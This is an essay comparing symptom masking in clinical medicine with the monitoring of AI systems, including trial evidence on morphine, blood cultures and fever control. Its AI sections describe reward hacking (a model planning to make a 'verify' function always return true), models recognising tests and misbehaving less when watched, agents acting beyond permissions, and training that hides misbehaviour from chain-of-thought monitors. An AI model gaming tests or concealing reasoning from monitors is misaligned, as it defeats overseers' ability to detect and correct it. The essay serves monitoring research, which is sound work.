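# Lessons from symptom masking in clinical medicine for monitoring AI systems

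## What symptom masking is and what AI monitors read

Symptom masking occurs when a treatment weakens a sign of disease but leaves the disease in place. The usual example comes from emergency surgery. A patient arrives with severe abdominal pain, which could be caused by a gut infection that will pass by itself or a perforated appendix that needs an operation within hours. To find out, the surgeon presses on the abdomen, notes where it hurts and feels whether the muscles tighten. Morphine would relieve the pain, but it might also dull the tenderness that indicates a need for surgery. Many doctors have therefore made patients wait for pain relief, following the surgeon Zachary Cope. *Preoperative pain treatment in acute abdomen in Osogbo, Nigeria* (Agodirin, Oguntola and colleagues, 2013) quotes his view that "it is really kind to withhold morphine". Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for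 morphine injection still states that the drug may obscure the diagnosis in acute abdominal conditions.

AI developers have a similar problem. A developer who finds that a model misbehaves can apply a mitigation, meaning a change to the model or its surroundings that should reduce harm. The same change may also remove the evidence that would show the misbehaviour is continuing.

### From condition to decision

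A condition, such as an inflamed appendix, produces a signal, such as tenderness at one spot. The doctor uses the signal to make a diagnosis, then uses the diagnosis to decide whether to operate or wait. Agodirin and colleagues chose a change in diagnosis as the main outcome of their trial of the painkiller tramadol because clinical features lead to the diagnosis and the diagnosis leads to the treatment. They also say that a well-conducted history and examination lead to the diagnosis in about 70% of cases, so the diagnosis often depends on what the doctor can hear and feel at the bedside.

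A change in a patient's physical signs does not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations* (Payne and Neupane, 2026) reviewed 16 randomized trials and found that pain relief changed tenderness or rigidity in some trials, with no consistent rise in diagnostic error.

The signal alone is also ambiguous. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have a disease and that an examination has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it detects 90% of true cases. Leaving false alarms aside, 36 patients show the sign. After a treatment only 18 do. Perhaps the treatment cured half of the sick patients, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. Or it cured nobody and halved the sensitivity of the examination, since 40 × 0.45 = 18. In general the number of positive findings is

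*positives = N × p × s*,

where *N* is the number of patients, *p* the share who have the condition and *s* the sensitivity. A count of positives gives only the product of *p* and *s*. Less disease and less visible disease look the same until someone brings in other evidence, such as a scan, an operation or several weeks of follow-up.

Pain relief can even make a signal easier to detect. Surgeons were already teaching that opium masks acute abdominal disease when Courtney (1907) published *The Advantages to Be Gained by the Administration of Morphia*, which accepted the rule for some diseases but objected to applying it to all. One of Courtney's patients was a woman of 53 whose abdomen was so tender and rigid that pressing on it revealed nothing. The provisional diagnosis was appendicitis. A few hours after she was given a morphine suppository, a full examination was possible and found a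 small ovarian cyst, which had apparently twisted on its stalk. An operation a week later confirmed the finding. Courtney picked the cases to make a point, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a painkiller can reduce one sign and make another detectable.

### How developers train a model, and how a model cheats

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

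Many current models write out a chain of thought (CoT), text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares it to a pupil's working, which shows the reader how the pupil reached the answer. The CoT is useful for monitoring because of how models are trained. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training score normally depends on the final result, and that training shapes the reasoning text only through its contribution to that result. The text can therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, including an intention to misbehave.

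Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model would put such things in writing. On hard tasks, it may have to. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through text the model has already written, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through that text. On easier tasks, the model may write down its reasoning only because it tends to, and further training can weaken that tendency more easily than it can weaken the need to write on hard tasks.

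Developers most often look in this text for reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a case from the training of a frontier model that was working on code that had to pass a set of tests. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could "fudge" by making the "verify" function always return true, so that the tests would pass whatever the rest of the code did. GPT-4o, which was monitoring the model's reasoning, detected the hack. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding the answers to test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems among the things that current systems routinely do to score well.

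### What monitors read

GPT-4o was acting as a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads signals and raises alerts. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. After an alert, an automated system can block the action or replace it with a safer one, or a person can investigate.

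AI monitors can read several kinds of signal. Actions are what the model does through its tools, such as running a command or sending a message. Outputs are the answers it returns. The reasoning text, or chain of thought (CoT), often shows a plan before the model acts on it. Internal activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output, and a monitor needs special methods to interpret them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists the state of the hardware and the system's effects in the world as signals. The most common monitor in practice is a language model that reviews another model's actions, its CoT, or both, as described in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

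The medical chain carries over to this arrangement link by link.

| Link | Patient with abdominal pain | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Inflamed appendix | Tendency to reward hack |
| Signal | Tenderness when the surgeon presses | Reasoning text that plans a way round the tests |
| Reading | Diagnosis of appendicitis | Alert from the monitor |
| Decision | Operate | Retrain the model, or withhold it |

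Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell from the available signals what a model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it broadly, over actions, outputs and any other evidence. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines it as the degree to which the CoT reflects the model's internal computation. The difference matters when a developer reports that monitorability has fallen, because a model with an uninformative CoT may still be easy to catch by its actions.

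*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring the CoT. The text has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, be in readable human language, and match the computation that the model performed. A monitor then has to catch the harmful behaviour, and it has to do better with the text than it would with the actions alone. Monitoring fails if any one of these conditions is not met. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By OpenAI's account, which Davies and Bearman cite, its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the agents, but it was not running at the time.

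Models from several developers are becoming harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. In their pre-release tests, Taylor and colleagues also found that some of the properties behind monitorability were weakening faster than they had expected.

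OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces much of this to ordinary progress rather than safety measures. Models that predict text better, and some new architectures, can do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give a model more control over what its CoT contains. OpenAI treats measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability can also improve early in reinforcement learning, depending on the training data. If a developer sees fewer alerts after applying a mitigation, the mitigation may have fixed the problem or masked it, or the signal may have been fading anyway.

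### Four ways in which a treatment quiets a signal

Treatments, and mitigations with them, can weaken a signal by four routes.

- The treatment removes the condition. A surgeon takes out the inflamed appendix and the tenderness goes with it; a developer trains a model to solve its tasks as intended, and plans to cheat disappear from its reasoning because the model no longer makes them.
- The treatment hides the expression of the condition. Ibuprofen and ketoprofen can mask the symptoms of an infection and so delay its treatment, a risk for which the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended a warning, as Torjesen (2020) reported in the *BMJ*; a developer who trains a model to keep offensive content out of its CoT may get cleaner text that, as Korbak and colleagues caution, reflects the model's decisions less faithfully.
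- The treatment alters the test. Morphine narrows the pupils, which doctors check for signs of brain injury, and so it may obscure such an injury, according to a drug label reproduced by NDCList; a developer who withholds raw reasoning text from outsiders because it sometimes contains dangerous information leaves an outside evaluator to test the same model on less evidence.
- The treatment selects for silent forms. Some malaria parasites lack the protein that common rapid tests detect, and where health workers treat only the patients who test positive, those parasites survive and spread; a developer who rewards a model for avoiding a monitor's alerts may reinforce the misbehaviour that the monitor misses, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts training on monitor outputs as a risk to the monitors themselves.

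In the earlier formula, a cure lowers *p*, while hiding the expression or altering the test lowers *s*. Selection can lower both, because it removes the visible cases and leaves the others. This makes selection the hardest of the four to recognise from a falling count of alerts.

In medicine, hiding is fairly easy to tell from selection. Fever can return when the ibuprofen wears off, whereas a parasite without the protein the test detects stays invisible to it after treatment stops. The distinction is less clear in AI models, because training that edits the reasoning text and training against a monitor both change the model itself, and neither change wears off. One training run can also have several effects at once. Penalising certain content in the CoT may remove some of the misbehaviour and, as Davies and Bearman warn, lead the model to hide the rest.

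Treatments can raise a signal as well as suppress it. Opioids may increase serum amylase, according to the FDA label for morphine injection. Doctors use a high amylase level as evidence of an inflamed pancreas, so a doctor who did not know about the morphine could mistake the side effect for disease.

### Who has to decide, and how far the comparison goes

Two parties in AI are in the surgeon's position. One is the developer who chooses a mitigation. Korbak and colleagues describe a developer who finds that monitorability has dropped during training and goes back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They also allow that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability when supervising the reasoning text makes the model much better behaved. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise leaves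 open that such supervision may be the right choice even if it reduces monitorability.

The other is the evaluator who judges a mitigation someone else chose. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating outside its permissions. An evaluator who sees the model only after the mitigation has been applied is in the same position as a surgeon who first examines a patient after morphine has been given.

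No published work appears to compare symptom masking with AI monitoring. The closest is an essay, *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, which compares deceptive AI systems to patients with an addiction, whose doctors learn to discount what they report and watch what they do. Symptom masking differs because the treatment, rather than the patient, hides the problem, and the patient may be entirely candid.

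Applying the medical evidence to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. It requires separate checks that the mitigation weakens the signal, that the monitor depended on that signal, that the lost alerts would have changed a decision, and that someone can later establish whether the condition was present. Medicine has a large advantage on the last point. *Randomized Clinical Trial of Morphine in Acute Abdominal Pain* (Gallagher, Esses and colleagues, 2006) compared each doctor's first diagnosis with a final one based on scans, surgical findings and at least six weeks of follow-up. AI developers often have no comparably reliable way to establish whether a model is misaligned, because a misaligned model that can reason in its activations may still produce harmless-looking text.

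## Recording the signal before treatment: sepsis and pre-mitigation testing

A doctor who knows that a treatment will weaken a signal can sometimes record the signal first. Hospitals have a firm rule for doing this in sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the patient's organs. Sepsis accounts for about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international guideline. Patients need antibiotics quickly, but antibiotics kill the bacteria that a laboratory needs to identify the infection. If a nurse starts antibiotics before drawing blood, the laboratory may never find out which organism caused the illness.

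### Why antibiotics spoil a blood culture

For a blood culture, a nurse draws blood into bottles of nutrient broth, usually 8 to 10 ml in each, and the laboratory keeps the bottles warm so that any bacteria can grow. Once something grows, a conventional laboratory needs up to two days to identify it and another day or two to find out which drugs work against it, as Tabah, Lipman and colleagues explain in *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit* (2022). Doctors can't wait that long, so they start with drugs that cover the likely organisms, then use the culture to change a drug that doesn't work, switch to a narrower one, or stop treatment if there was no infection.

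A blood culture taken after a dose of antibiotic may show no growth because the drug has killed the bacteria in the bloodstream, or because the blood sample carried some of the drug into the broth, where it keeps suppressing growth. Some culture bottles contain materials that soak up antibiotic, but some work better than others. In *Comparative study of antibiotic adsorption capacity*, one of three systems detected more infections than the other two in simulated blood samples.

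Bacteria can survive in a lung or an abscess after they have cleared from the blood, so a negative blood culture doesn't show that the patient is cured. In the earlier formula, the antibiotic may lower the share of patients with bacteria in their blood (*p*), the sensitivity of the culture (*s*), or both, and a doctor who draws blood only after the first dose can't tell which.

Much of the evidence compares different patients. *Incidence of pathogen detection in blood cultures* (Scheer, Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) analysed 4,210 cultures from 580 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at a German university hospital. Pathogens grew in 29.7% of cultures taken without antibiotics and 18.1% of those taken during antibiotic treatment. The gap was wider in a later cohort from the same group, where 78 of 154 patients (50.6%) had a positive culture before antibiotics, compared with 112 of 405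 (27.7%) who were already receiving them. *In-depth analysis of sampling practice and yield of blood cultures* reports lower rates but the same pattern, with growth in 9.0% of bottles before treatment and 2.8% during it.

These comparisons could mislead, because patients already on antibiotics differ from those who are not. Some have been in hospital for longer, and some may have an infection that treatment has already cleared. In the later German cohort, the researchers adjusted for other differences and still found that prior antibiotics cut the odds of identifying a pathogen by about 60%, although they could adjust only for differences that had been measured.

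Sampling the same patient twice is better. The German researchers had cultures from before and after antibiotics for 35 patients. Twenty were positive before treatment, and nine of those were still positive afterwards, so the later cultures missed 11 of 20 known infections, or 55%. With only 20 positive patients, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. Tabah and colleagues report these counts but give the loss as 30.0%, which doesn't match them. They also give the size of the whole cohort as 599, although its two groups add up to 559.

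### The before-and-after study

Cheng, Stenstrom and colleagues designed a larger study to make this comparison (*Blood Culture Results Before and After Antimicrobial Administration*, 2019). Staff at seven emergency departments in Canada and the United States enrolled adults with signs of infection and either very low blood pressure or a high level of lactate, a marker of severe illness. They drew blood before the first antibiotic and again a median of 70 minutes after it. The researchers decided in advance that the largest clinically acceptable difference in sensitivity was 10%.

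Of 325 patients, 102 had a positive culture before treatment and 63 had one after it. The second culture fully reproduced the first in only 54 of the 102 patients, a sensitivity of 52.9%, so it lost some or all of the result in the other 47%. Comparing only the totals would put the loss at 38%, because the 63 include four patients whose first culture was negative and five whose second culture missed one of the original organisms or grew a different one.

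| Time from first dose to second culture | Patients positive before treatment | Second blood culture found the same organisms | Blood or other cultures found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–60 minutes | 45 | 64.4% | 77.8% |
| 61–120 minutes | 35 | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| 121–240 minutes | 21 | 42.9% | 66.7% |

The groups in the table are small, so the exact slope is uncertain. Testing samples of urine, sputum or wounds identified some of the infections that blood samples no longer showed, but about a third of the known infections across the whole study remained unidentified.

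Two cultures from an untreated patient can disagree by chance, and the study had no comparison group of patients who gave blood twice without receiving antibiotics in between. But if the cultures taken before and after antibiotics had been equally sensitive, chance should have produced about as many new positives as lost ones. Instead, 43 patients went from positive to negative and four from negative to positive.

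A smaller blood sample could explain some of the remaining difference, since two of the seven hospitals drew only one set of bottles after treatment. *The Relationship Between Blood Sample Volume and Diagnostic Sensitivity of Blood Culture* (Antillon, Saad and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of typhoid and estimated a sensitivity of 51% with 2 ml of blood and 65% with 10 ml. But the other five hospitals drew equal volumes before and after treatment, so volume is unlikely to account for most of the loss. NEJM Journal Watch concluded that the seven-hospital study supports the conventional advice to draw blood cultures before treatment.

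The typhoid studies also have a reference test outside the blood, a culture of bone marrow, where the bacteria are easier to find. Antillon and colleagues found that blood culture was 34% less sensitive in patients who had already taken antimicrobials, although the confidence interval ran from 4% to 54%. It was also 31% less sensitive after the first week of symptoms. A signal can therefore fade with time as well as with treatment, and a long gap between samples makes the two effects hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking the second sample soon after the first.

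A blood culture taken after antibiotics can still be useful. In *Rate and predictors of blood culture positivity after antibiotic administration* (2023), researchers followed 131 patients whose first culture had been positive and took another within 24 hours of a single antibiotic dose. Bacteria still grew in 55 of them (42.0%), and the odds of a positive result fell by about 11% with each hour after the dose. The researchers advise doctors who missed the chance to take a culture before treatment to take one as soon as possible afterwards. Antibiotics may not affect some genetic tests, since *PCR-based Sepsis@Quick test is superior in comparison with blood culture* found no fall in detection after treatment.

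### How the sepsis guideline joins speed and testing

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend taking blood cultures from adults with possible, probable or definite sepsis as soon as possible, ideally before giving antimicrobial drugs such as antibiotics. The guideline panel classes this as a strong recommendation, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

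The panel also advises when to give antimicrobials. Patients should get them immediately, ideally within an hour, if they have possible or confirmed septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) or probable or definite sepsis without shock. For other patients without shock, the advice depends on how likely infection is. If sepsis is possible, the panel suggests a rapid investigation, with antimicrobials given within three hours if concern about infection remains. If infection is unlikely, it suggests holding off on antimicrobials and watching the patient closely.

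*Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the guideline's two chairs, advises that even when blood is hard to draw, sampling should not cause a clinically meaningful delay to treatment, particularly in septic shock. Tabah and colleagues put the reasonable limit in shock at 15 to 45 minutes.

Doctors can meet both demands because drawing blood takes minutes, while waiting for the result takes days. Tabah and colleagues cite one study in which mortality in septic shock rose by 12% for each hour's delay, and another in which the risk of death from sepsis rose by 2% an hour. If the harm builds up evenly, five minutes spent drawing blood would raise the risk by roughly 1% on the higher estimate and 0.2% on the lower. A 45-minute delay would raise it by 9% or 1.5%. Drawing blood before treatment preserves a test that might otherwise lose about half of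 its positive results. Waiting two days for the laboratory would be indefensible on either estimate, so the doctor takes the sample, treats at once and reads the result later.

These estimates come from observational studies, which can't fully separate the effect of delay from other differences between patients. Tabah and colleagues also describe a study by Hranjec and colleagues that compared two periods in a surgical intensive care unit. In one, doctors gave antibiotics as soon as they suspected sepsis; in the other, they waited for laboratory confirmation unless the patient was in shock. Contrary to the other estimates, mortality was lower in the period when they waited. The comparison was not randomized, and some of the patients probably had no infection, but it supports the panel's decision to allow more time for diagnosis when the patient is less ill and the infection less certain.

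The evidence that the extra positive cultures help patients is weaker. Cheng and colleagues measured whether organisms grew, but did not test whether patients lived longer when doctors had the results. The case for culturing first rests partly on the reasonable belief that doctors choose better drugs when they know what they are treating.

A deadline for treatment can interfere with testing. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on blood culture practice and diagnostic stewardship* worried that the emphasis on fast antibiotics discouraged staff from taking blood cultures properly beforehand, especially the second set. Some said their hospitals tracked how quickly patients received antibiotics but did not routinely monitor blood cultures.

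### Whether lowering a fever delays recognition

Fever-lowering drugs are a purer case of symptom masking. Paracetamol, also known as acetaminophen, can bring down a patient's temperature without killing any bacteria.

Lowering a fever could change the result of sepsis screening. SCCM recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill patients with one of several scores, including SIRS. A patient screens positive on SIRS with at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. A patient whose only signs are a temperature of 38.6 °C and a high white cell count therefore screens positive. If paracetamol brings the temperature down to 37.5 °C, the same patient screens negative, although the infection has not changed.

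Fever is a limited signal even before treatment. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 61 of the 102 patients with a positive first culture had a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C when they arrived. The other 41 had bacteria in their blood but a temperature between those limits, so a doctor who relied on temperature alone would have missed them.

The best-known trial of fever control in infection is HEAT, which Young, Saxena and colleagues reported in *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection* (2015). They randomly assigned 700 feverish intensive care patients to paracetamol or a placebo every six hours. Patients on paracetamol spent a median of 23 of the first 28 days alive and out of intensive care, compared with 22 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By day 90, 15.9% of the paracetamol group and 16.6% of the placebo group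 had died. The drug lowered the average temperature by about 0.3 °C, so the trial tested only slight fever suppression.

Later work has reached similar results. In *Acetaminophen for Prevention and Treatment of Organ Dysfunction in Critically Ill Patients With Sepsis*, Ware, Files and colleagues (2024) gave paracetamol or a placebo to 447 patients, whether or not they had a fever. Days alive without organ support were nearly the same, at 20.2 with paracetamol and 19.6 with placebo. In *Fever therapy in febrile adults*, Holgersson, Ceric and colleagues (2022) pooled 42 trials of drugs and physical cooling and found no clear effect on deaths (risk ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.19).

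None of this shows whether fever control delays recognition. The patients in HEAT were already receiving antimicrobials for a known or suspected infection, so paracetamol could not have delayed the first diagnosis. It might still have hidden a second infection or a failing antibiotic, but intensive care staff have many other signs to go by. Mortality also combines every effect of the drug, so any benefit from easing the strain of a fever could offset any harm from a delayed diagnosis.

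To test whether paracetamol delays the recognition of sepsis, a trial would have to enrol people before anyone had diagnosed an infection, for example on an ordinary ward. Researchers would randomly assign paracetamol, establish afterwards who had developed sepsis, and compare how long those people had waited for antibiotics in each group.

The nearest evidence is observational. Henning and colleagues (2017), in *The Absence of Fever Is Associated With Higher Mortality*, studied emergency patients with suspected septic shock. Those without a fever were less likely to receive antibiotics and more likely to die. This suggests that doctors rely on fever, but it doesn't show that drugs had suppressed the fever in these patients. Some very ill patients can't mount a fever, and they may be more likely to die for that reason.

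The Society of Critical Care Medicine suggests against lowering a fever to improve outcomes in sepsis, based on very low-certainty evidence. This advice does not apply to drugs that doctors give for pain or comfort. A nurse giving paracetamol for comfort can record the temperature first, which preserves at least one reading of the signal without delaying treatment.

### Testing a model with and without its mitigations

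An AI developer can take a baseline in much the same way. Saving a checkpoint corresponds to drawing the blood, and testing it corresponds to waiting for the culture to grow. The developer can apply the mitigation as soon as the checkpoint is saved and test the checkpoint later.

Developers already do something similar when they test for dangerous abilities. Most released models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, which can hide what they can do. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about making a biological weapon, but refuses 90% of the time. It would give about six correct answers, the same score as a model that never refused but could answer only six. But someone who found a way around the refusals could get up to 60 correct answers from the first model.

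Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, called for tests on models without safety mechanisms that could obscure their capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and notes that this may need to be a separate variant of the model. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (2025) reports results for "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes tests on several snapshots of the models, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual training against harmful behaviour.

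A model version without refusal training is not always a true "before" sample. A developer may train it separately in a different way, so it can differ from the released model in more than its refusals. Testing it can show what a model could do if its refusals failed, but not how often the released model would misbehave. Removing the safety training may change the tendency to misbehave as well as the signs of it.

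A developer needs checkpoints saved during training to see how a tendency develops. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that early snapshots were too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that later training largely fixed this. By comparing the snapshots, Anthropic could link the improvement to the training done between them.

Comparing snapshots can also raise doubts about an improvement. For its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Anthropic compared the internal activations of earlier and later snapshots. Patterns associated with recognising a fake or test-like situation had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed some of those patterns, the model misbehaved more often. A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests could therefore be partly due to the model getting better at spotting tests, which researchers could not have discovered from the final model's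 test scores alone.

### What a stored series of checkpoints can reveal

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI used a stored series to study whether reinforcement learning trains a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to see from ordinary behaviour because the grader usually rewards what users and developers also want, so a model aiming for a high score will often behave the same way as one aiming to do the task well.

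The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often.

Testing only the last version would have shown that it tended to side with the grader, but not whether it did so before reinforcement learning began. Tests of the earlier versions showed that the tendency grew during training, much as cultures become less likely to be positive the longer after an antibiotic they are taken. The model had no safety training, so a mitigation could not have caused or hidden the change. The result comes from one model and one training run, so other models may develop differently.

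It also illustrates an advantage that stored checkpoints have over a patient's blood. The researchers could teach new beliefs to a copy of each version and keep the original intact. They could also apply a test that nobody had planned during training, whereas a hospital that didn't take a culture before treatment can't go back and take one.

Saving a checkpoint delays a mitigation far less than a difficult blood draw can delay an antibiotic. Developers already save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work, and making one more copy is quick compared with a training run, so they rarely have a good reason to begin a mitigation without one. Storing, testing and securing the checkpoint afterwards takes more resources. A stored model without refusal training would be valuable to a thief, so a developer has to protect it at least as carefully as the released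 version.

In urgent cases, when agents are already causing harm, the developer should stop them before running any tests. The model will still be on disk afterwards, but shutting down the system can erase records of the instructions the agents received, the tools they used, their messages to one another and the monitor's alerts. The developer needs to save these records before the rest of the baseline.

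### Where a baseline stops being useful

A baseline is most informative when only the mitigation has changed. The developer can give the old and new versions the same tasks, use the same monitor and record each task's result separately, because totals can understate a loss, as they did with the blood cultures. Running the old version twice on those tasks also helps, because models can behave differently from one attempt to the next. The second run shows how many alerts would have disappeared by chance, a comparison that the blood culture study lacked.

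The tasks often change as well. Suppose a monitor flagged 40 of 1,000 coding tasks before a mitigation and 20 of 1,000 different tasks a few months later. If the newer tasks offer half as many opportunities to cheat, the mitigation may have done nothing. A developer can check this by running the old model on the new tasks, but only if they kept its checkpoint and not just its score. Running the new model on the old tasks is less reliable, since those tasks may be in its training data.

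If the model changes, the baseline loses much of its value. A more capable successor may write out less of its reasoning, and so set off fewer alerts even with no new mitigation. The new model needs its own baseline, because the old checkpoint only shows how the old model expressed a tendency to cheat, and the same tendency may look different in the new one.

Even that baseline may already be partly treated. In the study by Scheer and colleagues, staff took 81.6% of the blood cultures from patients who were already on antimicrobial drugs. Developers can face a similar problem when they train a new model on text written by older ones. If the older models had learned to avoid certain kinds of reasoning, the new model may learn to avoid them too, before anyone applies a mitigation or saves the first checkpoint.

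## Testing decisions instead of signs: pain relief in acute abdominal pain

Trials of pain relief in acute abdominal pain test whether a weakened signal leads to worse decisions, a question the blood culture study left open. Since the 1980s, researchers in at least eight countries have randomly given patients an opioid or a placebo and compared the doctors' diagnoses. An opioid may mask a sign by making the abdomen less tender, but this harms the patient only if it leads to a worse decision, such as sending home someone with a perforated appendix.

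### From Cope's warning to its reversal

Surgeons were already avoiding early morphine when Zachary Cope's 1921 textbook on the acute abdomen spread the rule widely. Gallagher and colleagues write that Cope feared morphine would obscure the diagnosis and lead surgeons to operate too late. The main concern was peritoneal signs, which often mean that the patient needs an operation. When infection or leaking bowel contents irritate the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, the muscles above it tighten by reflex, and the patient feels pain when a doctor presses down or suddenly lets go.

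The warning made sense at the time. Doctors had no modern scans, no antibiotics to hold back an infection while they watched a case develop, and no drug to reverse an opioid if the patient became too drowsy to examine. They also gave far more morphine. *Opiates Given During the Evaluation of Abdominal Pain* (Newman, 2010) reports that doses were often 30 or 60 mg, whereas patients in the later trials typically received about 10 mg or less. Newman accepts that the older doses may have made an abdominal examination useless, so the modern trials don't show that Cope was wrong about the patients of 1921.

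Later editions of the textbook softened the advice and then reversed it. *Analgesia en abdomen agudo* (Kopitowski, 2006) quotes the 1987 edition, which still told doctors to withhold morphine until they had a diagnosis and a plan. By 1996 the book allowed pain relief once a "responsible surgeon" had examined the patient (Bond, 2006, *Should Narcotics Be Given to Patients with Abdominal Pain?*). The 20th edition called the belief that opioids obscure the picture "likely erroneous". Cope had written that withholding morphine only appeared cruel, but a later passage reproduced by the HMP Global Learning Network calls making patients wait hours for relief a "cruel practice".

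### One examination, by a doctor new to the patient

Gallagher and colleagues came closest to testing the situation Cope feared, in which a doctor first examines the patient after the morphine has taken effect. Between 2002 and 2004 they enrolled 160 adults at an emergency department in the Bronx, New York. All had been in pain for less than 48 hours, and an emergency physician had judged that each needed an opioid. The researchers randomly assigned them to morphine, at 0.1 mg per kilogram up to 10 mg, or to the same volume of salt water. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who had received morphine.

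Fifteen minutes later, an emergency physician not involved in the patient's care took a history and examined the patient once. The physician then chose the most likely diagnosis from a list, without seeing laboratory results or scans.

The researchers used a doctor who was new to the patient because a first examination would have influenced the second. Suppose a doctor feels a rigid abdomen, gives morphine and finds the abdomen soft 15 minutes later. The doctor remembers the rigidity and may still diagnose a perforation. A trial that used the same doctor twice could therefore find no loss of accuracy, even if a doctor who first saw the patient after the morphine would have missed the perforation.

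The researchers settled the final diagnosis after at least six weeks of follow-up, and up to 18 months for some patients. Two investigators then compared the first and final diagnoses without knowing which treatment the patient had received. They counted a difference as an error only if it could reasonably be expected to harm the patient's health. They disagreed about only two patients and, following a rule set in advance, counted both as errors.

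The median pain score fell by 33 mm on a 100 mm scale with morphine and by 2 mm with placebo. Physicians made 11 clinically important errors in each group, so their diagnoses were accurate for 86% of patients given morphine (67 of 78) and 85% of those given placebo (64 of 75). The difference was 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −11 to 12). The trial found no sign of harm, but it was designed to detect a difference of 20 points and could not rule out a loss of accuracy of up to 11 points.

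When the researchers counted only exact matches between the first and final diagnoses, morphine appeared to help, with 68% correct against 47% for placebo. But they ran this analysis after the trial, and the morphine group happened to include more patients with gallbladder or bile duct disease, while the placebo group included more with unexplained pain. If gallbladder disease is easier to diagnose at the bedside, that imbalance could explain some of the gap.

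The physicians also said whether they would admit each patient to hospital. Among patients who eventually needed admission, they chose it for 98% of the morphine group and 97% of the placebo group. But they also wanted to admit more than half of the patients who eventually went home, because admission was the safe choice so soon after arrival. If doctors admit nearly everyone, masking a sign is unlikely to change their decision.

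None of these provisional decisions affected the patients. Their own doctors continued to treat them, with access to every test, and could give more pain relief after the study examination. This made the trial ethical, but the trial therefore measured how well doctors could interpret an abdomen after morphine, not what would have happened if they had acted on that examination alone.

### Signs and diagnoses in the other adult trials

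Two of the earlier trials had little chance of detecting masking because the drug barely relieved pain. In 1986 Zoltie and Cust gave 288 hospital patients either buprenorphine, an opioid that dissolves under the tongue, or a placebo, and about half of each group felt better. In 2000 Mahadevan and Graff found that tramadol gave no clinically meaningful advantage over placebo. Gallagher and colleagues point out that such weak pain relief could explain why the drug and placebo groups looked alike.

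Attard and colleagues (1992) gave 50 patients an opium preparation equivalent to about 12.5 mg of morphine and gave another 50 a placebo. Surgical trainees made errors of diagnosis or management in 2 of the patients given the opioid and 9 of those given placebo. This difference of 14 percentage points (interval 2 to 26) favours pain relief and is the only statistically clear difference in accuracy among the trials that Gallagher and colleagues tabulate. But Gavriilidis, de'Angelis and Tobias (2019), in *To Use or Not to Use Opioid Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain*, rated the trial at high risk of bias in its randomization and blinding, so its result may overstate the benefit.

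Other trials compared diagnoses and also compared physical signs before and after treatment. The table combines results from Payne and Neupane, Gallagher and colleagues, and Bond. The finding on signs in Pace and Burke's trial comes from Karras's *Morphine analgesia for abdominal pain*.

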